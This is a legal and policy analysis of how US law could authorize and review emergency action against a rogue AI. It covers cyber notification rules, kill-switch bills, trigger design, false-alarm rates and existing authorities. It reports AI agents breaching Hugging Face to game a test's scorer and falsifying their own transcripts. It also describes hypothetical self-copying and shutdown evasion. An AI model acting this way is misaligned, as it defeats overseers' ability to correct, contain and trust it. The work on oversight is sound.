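The War Powers Resolution of 1973 also gives the president 48 hours to report to Congress after sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025). The report goes to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate, and must cover the circumstances, the legal authority, and the expected scope and duration. Unless Congress approves the action, the president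 must end it within 60 days, or 90 if troops need the extra time to withdraw safely. The 60 days run from the date the report was due, even if the president never sent it.

That makes it the only one of these notices with an automatic consequence for ignoring it, but presidents have found it easy to avoid. Between 1975 and March 2017 they submitted 168 reports under the resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Only one cited the clause that starts the 60 days. It concerned the *Mayaguez*, an American merchant ship that Cambodian forces seized in 1975, and the fighting was over by the time the president submitted it. The resolution does not define "hostilities." In 2011 the Obama administration argued that months of bombing in Libya did not qualify, partly because American forces faced little danger. On that reasoning, a cyber operation run from Maryland would almost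 never qualify.

A 2023 law partly fills this gap. The president must report to the defense and foreign affairs committees within 48 hours of any incident in which US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities. The report must give the legal authority, date, place, duration, other parties and casualties. President Biden delegated this duty to the defense secretary. The duty carries no 60-day limit, and lawyers could still argue about whether deleting files is an "attack."

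The remaining deadlines are longer. The secretary has 15 days to tell the armed services committees about each new delegation from the president and each plan approved under it. Every quarter, the Pentagon's policy chief, the head of Cyber Command and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, or their deputies, must brief the defense committees. Section 484 requires them to cover all offensive and significant defensive cyber operations of the previous quarter, any new presidential directives, legal issues and the readiness of the cyber forces. They must also provide a classified summary sheet and an unclassified memorandum. The section sets no penalty for skipping a quarter, though the same committees write the Pentagon's budget and can use it to respond.

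### One operation on the calendar

Suppose Russian military hackers are breaking into the computers of American ports. On January 15, 2027, the president delegates a mission against them to the defense secretary, who approves a plan on January 20. At noon on February 1, Cyber Command wipes the hackers' control server, which is in a commercial data center in a third country. Planners had rated the risk of retaliation as medium.

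| Deadline | What is due | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| January 30 | Notice of the president's delegation | Armed services committees |
| February 3, noon | Notice of a sensitive operation, and of the use of a cyber weapon if the tool was one | Defense committees |
| February 3, noon | War Powers report, but only if lawyers consider this hostilities | Speaker and president pro tempore |
| February 4 | Notice of the secretary's plan | Armed services committees |
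| After March 31 | Quarterly briefing | Defense committees |
| April 4 | End of the 60 days, if the operation counted as hostilities and was still going on | No notice required |
| March 1, 2028 | Annual report on named cyber operations | Defense committees |

The notice of the plan is due three days after the server is gone. This is lawful, and it means the committees could not have objected to the plan before it was carried out.

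The annual report is the most detailed of these documents. For each named operation, it must include the purpose, the countries or organizations affected, the methods, the units involved, the infrastructure used, the legal authority and the extra cost. But the U.S. Code exempts operations for which Congress has "otherwise been provided notice." The February operation could therefore be left out of the report because of the 48-hour notice, which has no required contents. The most sensitive operations may end up with the least detailed written record. Congress could fix this by deleting the exemption.

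If a rogue AI were on the same server instead of the Russian hackers, section 395 would not require notice, because the AI is not a country, a proxy force or a terrorist organization. The secretary could not trigger the requirement by deciding that Congress ought to know, because that discretion replaces only the risk estimate, not the list of targets. Section 396 would still require notice if the tool was an approved weapon. Otherwise, the defense committees might first hear of the operation in April. The same would be true of an operation against an ordinary criminal network such as TrickBot, unless its operators were working as a government's proxies.

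Section 395 also doesn't cover anyone outside the armed forces. An FBI team with a warrant answers to a judge, but the companies in the August 2026 program work under the Justice and Homeland Security departments, according to *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), so their actions would not require notice under Section 395. A drafter should base the duty to give notice on the effect on somebody's computer, regardless of who causes it or who the target is.

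### How well the reporting has worked

There seems to be no public audit of whether the 48-hour notices arrive on time or contain anything useful. The available evidence is indirect and mostly concerns whether reviewers can get information at all.

In January 2011, Salon's *Senators say military cyber ops not reported* described a Senate document showing that the Pentagon had left clandestine cyber activities out of a classified report to Congress on secret military actions. Michael Vickers, the official answering the senators' questions, suggested that the law did not specifically list such operations, according to emptywheel's *Hiding Our Cyberwar from Congress*. Two years later, Congress created the quarterly cyber briefings. Reporting improved only after senators noticed the omission, and omissions are hard to notice when the operations are secret.

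Preparations for an attack pose a similar problem. *The Bloody Nose* (Ali 2019) argued that section 395 would not change oversight of operations that prepare for a later physical attack. Congress has since rewritten the section's definition, but it still requires an intended "cyber effect," and planting dormant software may not meet that test. In June 2019 The New York Times reported that American operators had put disabling malware into Russia's energy sector for possible later use. President Trump denied the report. The defense committees might not learn of a similar operation today until the quarterly briefing.

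The dispute over NSPM-13, the secret August 2018 memorandum on delegating cyber operations, was about whether Congress could see the rules themselves. The Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its cyber subcommittee asked for the text in writing and at hearings but did not get it. Roll Call's *House to Trump* (2019) reported that the House voted in July 2019 to demand it. Jim Langevin, who sponsored the demand, could not recall any other document of this significance being withheld.

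The Senate was calmer. Mike Rounds, the Republican who chaired its cybersecurity subcommittee, told Roll Call that he was "very comfortable with the briefings" and did not need to see the document. That is reasonable if the briefers are candid and complete, but a senator who has not read the document cannot check whether they are. The House's demand eventually became part of the annual defense bill, and members of both chambers then read the memorandum. Langevin found it reassuring, but MeriTalk reported that he still wanted measures of success beyond a count of operations. Congress prevailed because the Pentagon needs that bill every year, but it took until early 2020, by which time the military had been using the new process for more than a year.

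Professional auditors have also had trouble getting records. GAO, Congress's audit office, has a legal right to get Pentagon records within a reasonable time. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) found that it usually did. Of 741 GAO reviews over nearly three years, GAO cited only five as examples of serious delay. But the inspector general examined three of the five, all involving highly sensitive material such as operation plans, and found that GAO had waited 10 to 23 months. None of the three was about cyber operations, but records of those operations would be just as sensitive. GAO's head had the power to send the defense secretary a formal demand, which would have required an answer within 20 days, but never used it. Auditors who need the Pentagon's cooperation on hundreds of other reviews may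 be reluctant to make such a demand.

Sometimes there is no record to review. GAO's *DOD Cybersecurity* (2022) examined attacks on the Pentagon's networks and found that incident reports were often incomplete and that the department could not always show it had told the right leaders about critical incidents. One cause was that nobody was responsible for making sure the reports were done properly, a job the Pentagon has since assigned.

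### Japan and Canada

Japan requires prior approval except in emergencies. Two laws passed in May 2025 let designated police officers enter and disable a server involved in a cyberattack, including a server abroad, if leaving it alone could cause serious harm to people or property. The prime minister can also order the Self-Defense Forces to act against especially organized and planned attacks from outside Japan. The police and the Self-Defense Forces must normally get approval from a new independent commission, whose members the prime minister appoints with parliament's consent. If there is no time, they may act first and notify the commission afterward, and it can then recommend corrections. They must also consult the foreign minister if the server is abroad.

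The government chose October 1, 2026, as the start date for these operations, so it is too early to judge the results. How often officials use the emergency exception will be important, because if they use it for most operations, the commission will mostly be reviewing operations that are already finished, whatever lawmakers intended. The police version would suit a rogue AI better than the military one. It depends mainly on the danger, while the military version requires an organized foreign attack, and an AI acting for nobody is hard to describe that way.

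Canada authorizes cyber operations for a set period instead of one at a time. Since August 2019, the defense minister has been able to authorize the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), Canada's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, to run them abroad for up to a year. The foreign minister must request or consent to active operations, which disrupt foreign threats, but need only be consulted on defensive ones. CSE may not direct either kind at Canadians or at anyone in Canada. It must report the results to the defense minister within 90 days of the authorization's end, and a copy goes to the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), an independent body that can see almost all of CSE's classified records.

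NSIRA's first review of these powers found that CSE's applications were too vague for ministers to understand what they were approving. Its second found that the operations were lawful and that the legal and foreign policy assessments had improved. But NSIRA also reported so much difficulty getting information from CSE that it could not be confident the record was complete. GAO had a similar problem with the Pentagon's most sensitive records.

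Canada's model is the closer match for a standing authorization because CSE does not have to ask ministers about each server. Its weakness, which NSIRA identified, is that an annual permission in vague terms gives a reviewer no definite standard for judging the operations. Japan's commission will at least know what each team asked to do. A country could combine the two models by approving a precise class of emergency action every year and having an independent body examine each use within days.

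### Whether later review restrains anyone

Supporters of delegation often describe it as an exchange in which officials act quickly and answer for it later. They have a point, since an officer who expects a skeptical outsider to read the file afterwards will probably check the target more carefully before acting. Review can also correct a policy. The Joint Chiefs changed the rules of engagement after the Stark and Vincennes incidents, and the Canadian assessments improved after NSIRA's first report.

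But an investigation could not undo the deaths of the 290 people on Flight 655. By then, the most that could come of a review was compensation, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay their families $61.8 million. The owner of a server that Cyber Command wiped by mistake would be worse off in one respect, because neither the 48-hour notices nor the quarterly briefings entitle the owner to be told or to claim compensation.

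Reviewing operations afterwards therefore restrains officials fairly well in persistent engagement, because Cyber Command conducts many similar operations and Congress can narrow next year's permissions if this year's went badly. It works poorly for a single drastic act against a rogue AI, since there may be no second occasion on which to apply the lesson, and an official who believes thousands of lives are at stake is unlikely to be thinking about a later briefing. The limits on such an act have to be in the authorization itself.

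Review can do more if it begins while the action is still reversible. A block on a server's traffic could lapse after 48 hours unless an outside reviewer agreed to continue it, much as emergency surveillance already needs a court's approval afterward. The agency would then have a strong reason to report the block, because its permission would end if it didn't. The War Powers Resolution uses the same idea, but its 60-day limit is far too long for a cyber operation, and the president's own lawyers decide whether the 60 days have begun.

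Reviewers can also make officials too cautious if they examine only the times somebody acted, because doing nothing then becomes the safe choice for officials' careers. The reprimand of Stark's captain was harsh, but it showed other captains that they could also be punished for failing to act. A reviewer of a rogue AI authorization should also examine alerts that led to no action, such as OpenAI's in June 2026.

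### The record a reviewer needs

The Vincennes investigators could be fair to the captain because they had both the ship's recordings and the crew's testimony. The recordings let them check the memories of frightened people, but from the recordings alone they might have concluded that he ignored his instruments.

The Pentagon's annual report covers some of what a reviewer of a cyber operation would need.

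| Question | Record that would answer it | In the annual report? |
|---|---|---|
| What did the official know when deciding? | Alerts, logs and messages, with times | No |
| What permitted the action? | The authorization and the legal advice | The legal authority only |
| What did the team do, and to which machines? | Every command sent and every address it went to | Methods and infrastructure in general terms |
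| Could somebody else have stopped the threat? | Requests to the owner or host, and their answers | No |
| Who else suffered? | A copy of each machine's state before and after, and owners' complaints | The nature of the impact |
| When did the threat end, and when did the action end? | Monitoring records for both | No |

Deleting an AI system may destroy the best evidence of whether it was dangerous, so the team should first save an offline copy, unless copying would let the harm continue. The reviewer would also need the system's logs and the developer's records of the instructions given to it. Even these may leave questions unanswered, as AISI found when it tried to work out what its own agents had understood. If the defenders used AI agents, the reviewer would need the same records for those agents.

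Computers should create most of this record and store it where the team cannot alter it, because people handling an emergency at 3 a.m. will keep worse notes than officials doing routine work. In GAO's 2022 audit, Pentagon officials said they often notified people of a leak of their personal data by telephone, in person or by email, and kept no record of it. The authorization should also set a deadline, in days, for handing over the records, so that a reviewer entitled to see them does not wait 23 months.

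## Drafting the trigger for action against a rogue AI

Canada's reviewers found it hard to judge cyber operations that ministers had approved in vague terms. A vague trigger for action against a rogue AI would make that action hard to judge too, and officials would also have to argue about the trigger's meaning during the emergency. A drafter can base the trigger on the harm an AI has done, its conduct, its capability, or an official's decision to designate it as dangerous.

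Suppose a model copies itself from its developer's network to a rented server on Monday. On Tuesday it evades a shutdown command, on Wednesday it breaks into a power company's network, and on Thursday it causes a blackout in Cleveland.

| Trigger | When officials could first act | Evidence they would need | Likeliest mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Thursday | Proof of the damage and of its cause | Acting too late |
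| Conduct | Monday, if the trigger covers copying | Logs and network records | Taking a fault or an authorized test for an escape |
| Capability | Before Monday | Test results, mostly from the developer | Stopping a model that would never have misbehaved |
| Designation | Whenever an official names the model | Whatever the law requires | Naming it too late, or naming every copy because of one |

A trigger based on harm produces the fewest false alarms, because harm such as a blackout is easy to confirm. But officials would still have to show that the AI, and not a storm, caused the blackout, and that could take days.

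A trigger based on an AI's capabilities would allow the earliest action, but on the weakest evidence. The June 2026 export order against Anthropic worked roughly this way, since officials feared what people might do with the company's models. Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, and warn that models may behave differently in tests. Capability is more useful for deciding which companies must prepare than for triggering action. The AI Kill Switch Act already uses the cost of computing as a rough substitute for capability.

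Designation spares people in the field from judging the AI themselves, but whoever designates it still needs a reason. Designation works better as the last step, after officials have evidence of what the AI has done.

That leaves conduct, which provides evidence about the particular system before it does serious damage. The obvious acts to list are copying itself, resisting shutdown and breaking into computers, but each can be innocent. Backup software copies model weights every night, a server may automatically restart an agent that someone has just switched off, and companies hire security firms to test their networks by breaking in. A conduct trigger therefore has to specify whose permission the act lacked.

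### What counts as an incident under the AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would let the secretary of homeland security order a shutdown after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The U.S. House of Representatives draft lists four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
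- the system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second kind requires harm. The incident must already have occurred, but the secretary could act against the model in the example on Tuesday, two days before the blackout.

The secretary could not act on a warning alone. If a fault disabled a model's off switch and the developer reported it while the model was still working normally, the developer would have lost control in the ordinary sense. But no covered incident would have occurred, because nobody had sabotaged anything and the model had no unintended goal. The draft mentions "credible risk" of an incident only where it describes the milder controls that companies might have to build. Rep. Ted Lieu's office announced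 the bill as a kill switch for systems that "can cause catastrophic harm," which sounds broader than the bill's emergency power.

All four kinds exclude anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its flaws. The exclusion's purpose is sensible, since a developer that had to report every bad result it provoked might test less.

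But the exclusion would probably have kept the OpenAI breach of July 2026 outside the bill, because it began during a test. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* also concludes that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power. Government lawyers could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment," and that OpenAI's environment stopped being controlled when the agents reached the public internet on July 8. OpenAI's lawyers would point to "other structured testing," which the bill does not define. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed that month would raise the same dispute, because they also happened during tests.

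The bill's second problem is that it leaves out models that a company uses only internally, as Broadband Breakfast also notes. The secretary might have been able to stop GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that played a smaller part in the attack, but not the research model that OpenAI holds mainly responsible. Kwon and Casper (2026) found similar gaps in other rules for advanced AI. Some apply only to released models, and some have broad research exemptions with unclear limits.

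Congress could keep the testing exclusion but end it when a system acts on a computer whose owner has not agreed to the test. Developers could still provoke their models as much as they liked on their own machines.

A rival House bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has a forward-looking trigger. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an "imminent catastrophic risk" as a present or impending risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model's escape from its developer's control. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could then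 restrict even a model that its developer uses only internally.

This would fix both problems with the Kill Switch Act, but the threshold is high. Officials would have struggled to show, on the evidence available in July, that agents trying to beat a test were about to cause a billion dollars in damage. The duty to report incidents to the government is much wider. It covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and some deception of the developer, even when they cause no harm. *Congress moves at tech pace* observes that the government would learn about many incidents but could act only on large ones. The bill's testing exclusion is also narrower, applying only to deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it.

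The FRONTIER Act's summary describes the commerce secretary's power as the only way for any federal actor to restrict an advanced model because of imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed the act, a separate authorization against rogue AI might need an exemption from it.

### Why the trigger should not depend on goals

The Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control clause requires officials to know what the system was trying to do. After the Hugging Face breach, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating this, among other questions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts of their actions and reasoning, and used roughly $400,000 worth of AI services to analyze them. They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging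 Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to look for answers, as earlier accounts had said. OpenAI was cooperating and the attack was over, so the researchers could learn far more than an official would with two hours and a reluctant company.

Even a complete answer might not settle the legal question. OpenAI wanted its agents to pass the test but did not want them to cheat. The company's lawyers could say that OpenAI intended the goal but not the methods. Government lawyers could answer, using the same transcripts, that fooling the scorer had become a goal in itself.

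The bill gives four examples of a loss-of-control scenario, and they are easier to observe:

- acting against instructions in a high-stakes setting
- changing safety restrictions without authorization
- subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- gaining unauthorized access to the system's own weights

But the bill presents these as ways of pursuing an unintended goal, so it is unclear whether the conduct alone is enough. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the reference to goals.

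The clause may also catch ordinary malfunctions. Suppose a hospital tells its AI scheduler to keep two beds free, and the scheduler fills them because it misreads a date. It has acted against instructions in a high-stakes setting. Anyone who infers goals from behavior could find an unintended goal here, as in almost any software bug. The secretary would be unlikely to shut down a model over this error, since the order must be proportionate, but the company might have to report it as a covered incident. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, warn that unclear definitions encourage people to raise false alarms.

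Excluding malfunctions altogether would be a mistake too. Stix and colleagues argue that a "pure malfunction" could set off a disaster even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. Software that opens a power company's circuit breakers cuts off electricity whether it has a bad goal or a bad sensor.

Researchers' definitions of loss of control mostly don't refer to an AI's goals, but they have another weakness as triggers, which is that they depend on how severe the consequences are or how hard it is to regain control. The RAND definition, from Somani and colleagues, requires potentially catastrophic consequences. Stix and colleagues sort incidents into three degrees by how much harm they do and how hard they are to interrupt. A "deviation" falls short of a national-level event, "bounded" loss of control does great damage but can still be contained, and "strict"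 loss of control ends in human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses a definition from that year's International AI Safety Report, which covers only AI systems that are outside anyone's control and for which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible.

| Definition | Would the Hugging Face breach have met it? |
|---|---|
| Somani and colleagues | Arguable, depending on how likely a catastrophe has to be |
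| Stix and colleagues | Probably only as a deviation |
| Gruetzemacher | No, because OpenAI could still end the test runs |

These answers are reasonable for planners focusing on the worst cases, but they come too late for an official on duty, because nobody knows how costly it will be to regain control until somebody tries. Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification out of the framework, though he suggests that catastrophic incidents may often be easier to detect than lesser ones.

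Both frameworks do help officials decide how strongly to respond. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short summary of the work by Stix and colleagues, recommends different legal obligations for each degree. Gruetzemacher separates accidental incidents, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which an AI works against the people trying to stop it. He would handle accidents with automatic cutoffs, like those that halt stock trading, and adversarial incidents with deliberate, escalating measures. Officials may not know at first which kind they are facing, but within hours they can apply an imperfect test by watching whether the AI finds a way around each new block.

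### How many alarms would be false

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when real incidents are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that officials receive 10,000 alerts a year about AI systems, and 10 of them concern a real rogue AI. Suppose also that a test flags 99% of the real cases and 1% of the others.

On average, the test will flag 9.9 of the 10 real cases and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones, or 1%. Officials will therefore see about 110 flagged alerts, of which only 9% are real. They could then run a second test of the same quality on those 110.

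| | Real cases | Harmless cases | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alerts | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by one test | 9.9 | 99.9 | 9% |
| Flagged by two independent tests | 9.8 | 1.0 | 91% |

The second test adds few missed cases. Officials would miss a real rogue AI about once in ten years with one test and about once in five years with two. But the second test takes time, and the 91% figure depends on the tests being independent, meaning that a harmless case the first test wrongly flags is no more likely than any other harmless case to be wrongly flagged by the second.

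Tests often share a weakness. Two programs that read the same server log will both raise a false alarm if the log's clock is wrong. If one in ten of the first test's false alarms has a cause that also fools the second, the share of joint alarms that are real falls from 91% to about 47%. If half do, it falls to about 16%. A second test that repeats the first leaves the share at 9%, although officials may feel more confident because both tests raised an alarm.

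If two tests rely on the same transcript, an agent that falsifies it could also cause both to miss a real incident. OpenAI's agents looked for ways to falsify the transcripts of their own actions because they wrongly believed the scorer would read them. METR found that they had succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

Good confirmation comes from another organization's records. Stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already revoked led OpenAI to connect the attack it was investigating to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server, as well as an outside storage account that OpenAI had traced to its own agents. Because the two companies had collected their evidence separately, the match strongly suggested that they were investigating the same attack.

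Officials can also improve the odds by being stricter about which alerts they test. If they tested only alerts that matched a narrow list of conduct, and this ruled out 9,000 of the harmless ones, one test would flag about 20 cases and half would be real. If they added a second independent test, about 99% of the cases flagged by both would be real.

Nobody knows the true numbers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents acting against people's intentions, across all the major AI companies. That category is much broader than incidents that would justify government action. If fewer than one alert in a thousand is a real emergency, the share of false alarms will be higher than in the example.

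How many mistakes are tolerable depends on which action officials take. A hundred mistaken one-hour network blocks a year would be a nuisance, while a hundred mistaken deletions could ruin businesses. Even if officials were right 91% of the time, about one action in eleven would hit an innocent system.

### A model trigger

The following wording is for an authorization in US law. "Operator" means whoever last had lawful control of the AI system.

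1. The director of CISA, or a duty officer whom the director has named in writing, may make a finding against an AI system on reasonable grounds to believe that all of these are true:
   - The system has entered or taken control of a computer without the owner's permission, or has copied itself to a computer without the operator's permission.
   - The system is still running one hour after officials asked the operator to stop it, or officials could not identify and reach the operator within an hour. Officials may shorten the hour if waiting would endanger life.
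   - If the system continues, it is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, interrupt an essential service, or become much harder to stop.
2. The evidence must come from at least two sources that do not rely on the same records. One source is enough for an action that officials can fully reverse and that ends within 24 hours.
3. The official may make the finding whatever the system's goal, during a test as well as in ordinary use, and whether or not somebody is directing the system. If the official concludes that a person, company or state is directing it, the finding lapses 24 hours later.
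4. Otherwise the finding lapses after 48 hours, or sooner if the operator shows that it has regained control. The official may renew it for another 48 hours only by making a new finding on current evidence.

**The conduct.** Intrusion and self-copying need separate tests of permission. An AI that copies itself to a server it pays for has the server owner's permission to use it, so only the lack of permission from the AI's operator shows that something is wrong. A security firm testing a client's network with the client's permission falls outside the trigger. The wording leaves out concealment because officials could not establish it without knowing what the AI was thinking.

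With the one-hour request, officials do not have to decide whether the AI is "out of control." They can see whether the operator has stopped its system, and they do not need to know whether an operator that hasn't done so failed, refused or misunderstood. The request also gives a capable company the chance to end the problem itself. An hour is a compromise, since many companies could not investigate an alert properly in that time but could pause the system while they investigated.

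The condition about likely harm keeps the trigger from covering an agent that entered an unprotected website and did nothing there. Evidence of capability, such as the developer's test results, belongs under this condition because it may show what the AI could do next. The condition uses no dollar figure because nobody can add up the losses in the first hours. The words "much harder to stop" cover an AI that is copying itself but hasn't yet hurt anyone, a case that doesn't fit well under the military definitions of hostile act and hostile intent. Officials are also most likely to stretch these words, so the written finding should identify where the AI could spread and why that would matter.

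**The evidence.** "Reasonable grounds" is close to the standard for entering a building in an emergency. A single alert with a 9% chance of being real would not meet it. The evidence would be much stronger if the system had also entered someone else's computer and kept running after a request to stop. The second source could be the victim's records or the hosting company's, as long as it doesn't also rely on the operator's logs. A reversible block lasting one day needs only one source, because checking the second may take longer than the AI needs to spread.

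CISA's director should make the finding, because the director can already order agencies to disconnect their systems on short notice. If the director does not answer, the duty officer should make it. The operator should not, because it has a commercial reason to keep its system running and may not recognize the danger, as OpenAI's on-call staff did not in June. A cabinet secretary would be more accountable but slower, and after the dispute over Anthropic's models, companies might suspect a political motive. CISA would need AI specialists on call, since it was short of staff even for the SolarWinds response.

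**An AI that somebody is directing** is not rogue, but officials may need days to find out whether anybody is directing it. If they first had to prove that nobody was, they could not have acted for Hugging Face in the week when it did not know whose agents had attacked it. The model trigger therefore covers the AI while officials investigate. Once they conclude that a gang or a government is directing it, they have a day to switch to a warrant, a military order or another power meant for human opponents. Without that limit, they could use the rogue AI power to avoid the approvals that those other powers require. A gang that has lost control of its agents is no longer directing them, so the finding would stay in force.

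**When it lapses.** Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan. Those periods might suit a company that has to repair a model, but they are too long for a finding that one official may make at night on incomplete evidence. A limit that officials could not extend would also be dangerous. Gruetzemacher warns that lifting containment before removing the threat puts everyone back where they started. According to OpenAI, staff had reported by July 23 that they had shut down everything that used the research model's family. They later found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. A finding made on July 20 would have needed four renewals to remain in force until then.

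## Putting the authorization together and testing it

Under the model trigger, CISA's director or a duty officer could make a finding against a rogue AI about an hour after getting good evidence. The finding would have no effect unless a law let people act on it. The drafter therefore has to choose a legal form, list the permitted acts and decide who pays for mistakes.

### Choosing the legal form

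| Form | Can it set aside criminal law? | Can it reach private property? | Can officials issue it quickly? | Does it survive a change of president? | Can the public read it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military order | No | Rarely at home | Yes | Yes, until someone replaces it | In part |
| Presidential memorandum | No | Only under existing laws or with consent | Yes | Until a president revokes it | Only if the president publishes it |
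| Statute | Yes | Yes, within the Constitution | Usually not | Yes, until repeal or sunset | Yes |
| Authorization for the use of military force | Probably, for operations against the named enemy | The enemy's; doubtful for a bystander's | Within days of an attack | Yes | Yes |
| Standing court order | No, but it makes a particular search lawful | Yes, with probable cause | Within hours, once there are facts to show | Yes, but it usually lasts two weeks | Often only later |

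The president could immediately sign a memorandum that names duty officers, makes agencies share evidence and delegates a mission to Cyber Command. But the memorandum could not protect an FBI technician from liability under the hacking law or make a cloud company disconnect a customer.

Congress can authorize military force within days, but a law written that quickly may be badly drafted. The authorization it passed three days after September 11, 2001, covers "nations, organizations, or persons" connected to the attacks and has no end date. Presidents later used it against groups that did not exist in 2001. Reusing that text would give a president too much power over people without granting any power over software that acts on nobody's behalf.

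Only a statute can clearly both exempt officials from criminal law and bind a company that has done nothing wrong. Because Congress amends statutes slowly, this one should contain only what officials should not be able to change under pressure: the trigger, the permitted acts, the limits, the compensation and the end date. The secretary of homeland security could then sign an operating order under the statute. The order would name the duty officers, approve removal tools and list whom to call at night at each cloud company. The secretary could update the order in a day and keep parts of it secret, such as the methods for detecting a particular AI.

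There are good reasons to wait before legislating. Nobody has yet seen the kind of AI that would most need such a law, and researchers still disagree about what loss of control means. A president could misuse the power. In the summer of 2026, operators stopped their own agents once they understood the problem. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends planning for mandatory testing and information sharing in case voluntary arrangements prove inadequate. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) surveyed 24 US-based specialists about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures and found limited optimism about their feasibility. The survey dates from early 2025, before the containment failures.

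But if Congress waits for a disaster, it will probably write the law in the week after it. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) expect American policy on the most advanced AI to develop mainly through crises. Congress can reduce the risk by authorizing temporary disconnection now, which does limited harm if the definitions are wrong, and by requiring a judge's approval for anything permanent.

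The president could also make some progress without Congress. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) notes that the government can attach conditions to its contracts. The government could buy cloud services only from companies that agree to disconnect identified machines within an hour of a request. The paper also notes that the Defense Production Act lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and protect them from antitrust claims. If that part of the act is still in force, cloud companies could use it to agree on how to handle an escaped model.

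### Where the existing authorities stop

Bullock and colleagues considered whether the government could track and license advanced AI under existing laws, and their short answer was no. An emergency shutdown is a narrower task, but existing powers leave large gaps there too.

| Authority | Does it reach a rogue AI? | Word or limit that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing Rules of Engagement | Sometimes, mostly abroad | There must be a "use of force" or the threat of one |
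| NSPM-13 delegation | Unknown | The text is secret, and the president must have delegated the mission |
| Section 1642 | No | One of four named governments must be conducting the attacks |
| Counter-drone statutes | No | The target must be a drone |
| CISA and NSA emergency directives | Yes, on federal systems | They do not cover a private company's other systems |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act | Yes, on a firm's own systems | Anyone else's system requires written consent |
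| August 2026 contractor program | Almost certainly not | The target must be a "foreign group" |
| Search warrants | Yes, on computers in the United States | There must be probable cause and a criminal investigation |
| Emergency entry without a warrant | Yes | Only while somebody is in danger |
| Export controls | Barely | They restrict who receives a model, not whether it runs |
| Defense Production Act allocation | Doubtful | There must be a shortage |
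| Emergency economic powers | Only with a foreign link | The property must involve a foreign interest |
| Communications Act, section 706 | Doubtful | The power over wires requires war or the threat of war |

The last row may have an exception, because the part of section 706 that applies in any national emergency also covers some electronic "devices," which Bullock and colleagues think might include computers and servers. They consider that use unlikely, and a court might not accept that Congress meant data centers when it wrote about radio equipment.

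No authority in the table clearly lets an official order a private American data center to disconnect a machine when nobody's life is in danger. In the last section's example, this means that from Monday to Wednesday no official would clearly have had the authority to order the rogue AI's machine disconnected.

### What the published response plans assume

Several researchers have planned for a loss of control, but they say little about the law that would let anyone carry out their plans.

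The RAND study by Somani and colleagues would leave most of the work to developers, who would write escalation protocols, practice them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Governments would track computing resources, protect whistleblowers, and consider making companies report dangerous incidents. Developers already have the right to stop their own systems, so the plan's main legal requirement is a reporting law. The study's key recommendations do not include a government power to order a shutdown, so they do not cover a developer that refuses to stop its system or has lost control of it.

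Gruetzemacher plans for governments to act and sorts incidents into three classes by how much disruption they would justify.

- Class 0 measures affect at most one data center.
- Class 1 measures include shutting down groups of data centers and cutting network connections.
- Class 2 measures shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and could harm billions of people.

Each escalation against a resisting AI would need approval from a more senior official. Gruetzemacher says that preparing these escalations requires "national security-level authorization frameworks," but leaves the design of those frameworks to others. He also acknowledges that no country could manage a major incident without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty.

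The automatic cutoffs he proposes for accidents, which he calls circuit breakers, would be easier to set up. A company can install one on its own machines without new legal authority, and its customers can agree to it in their contracts. A national circuit breaker covering many companies would require a law.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined what the United States might do alone, at short notice, if an AI had spread around the world. One option is for the United States to wreck electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions. Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with strong electromagnetic pulses. Buildings might still shield the computers, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack.

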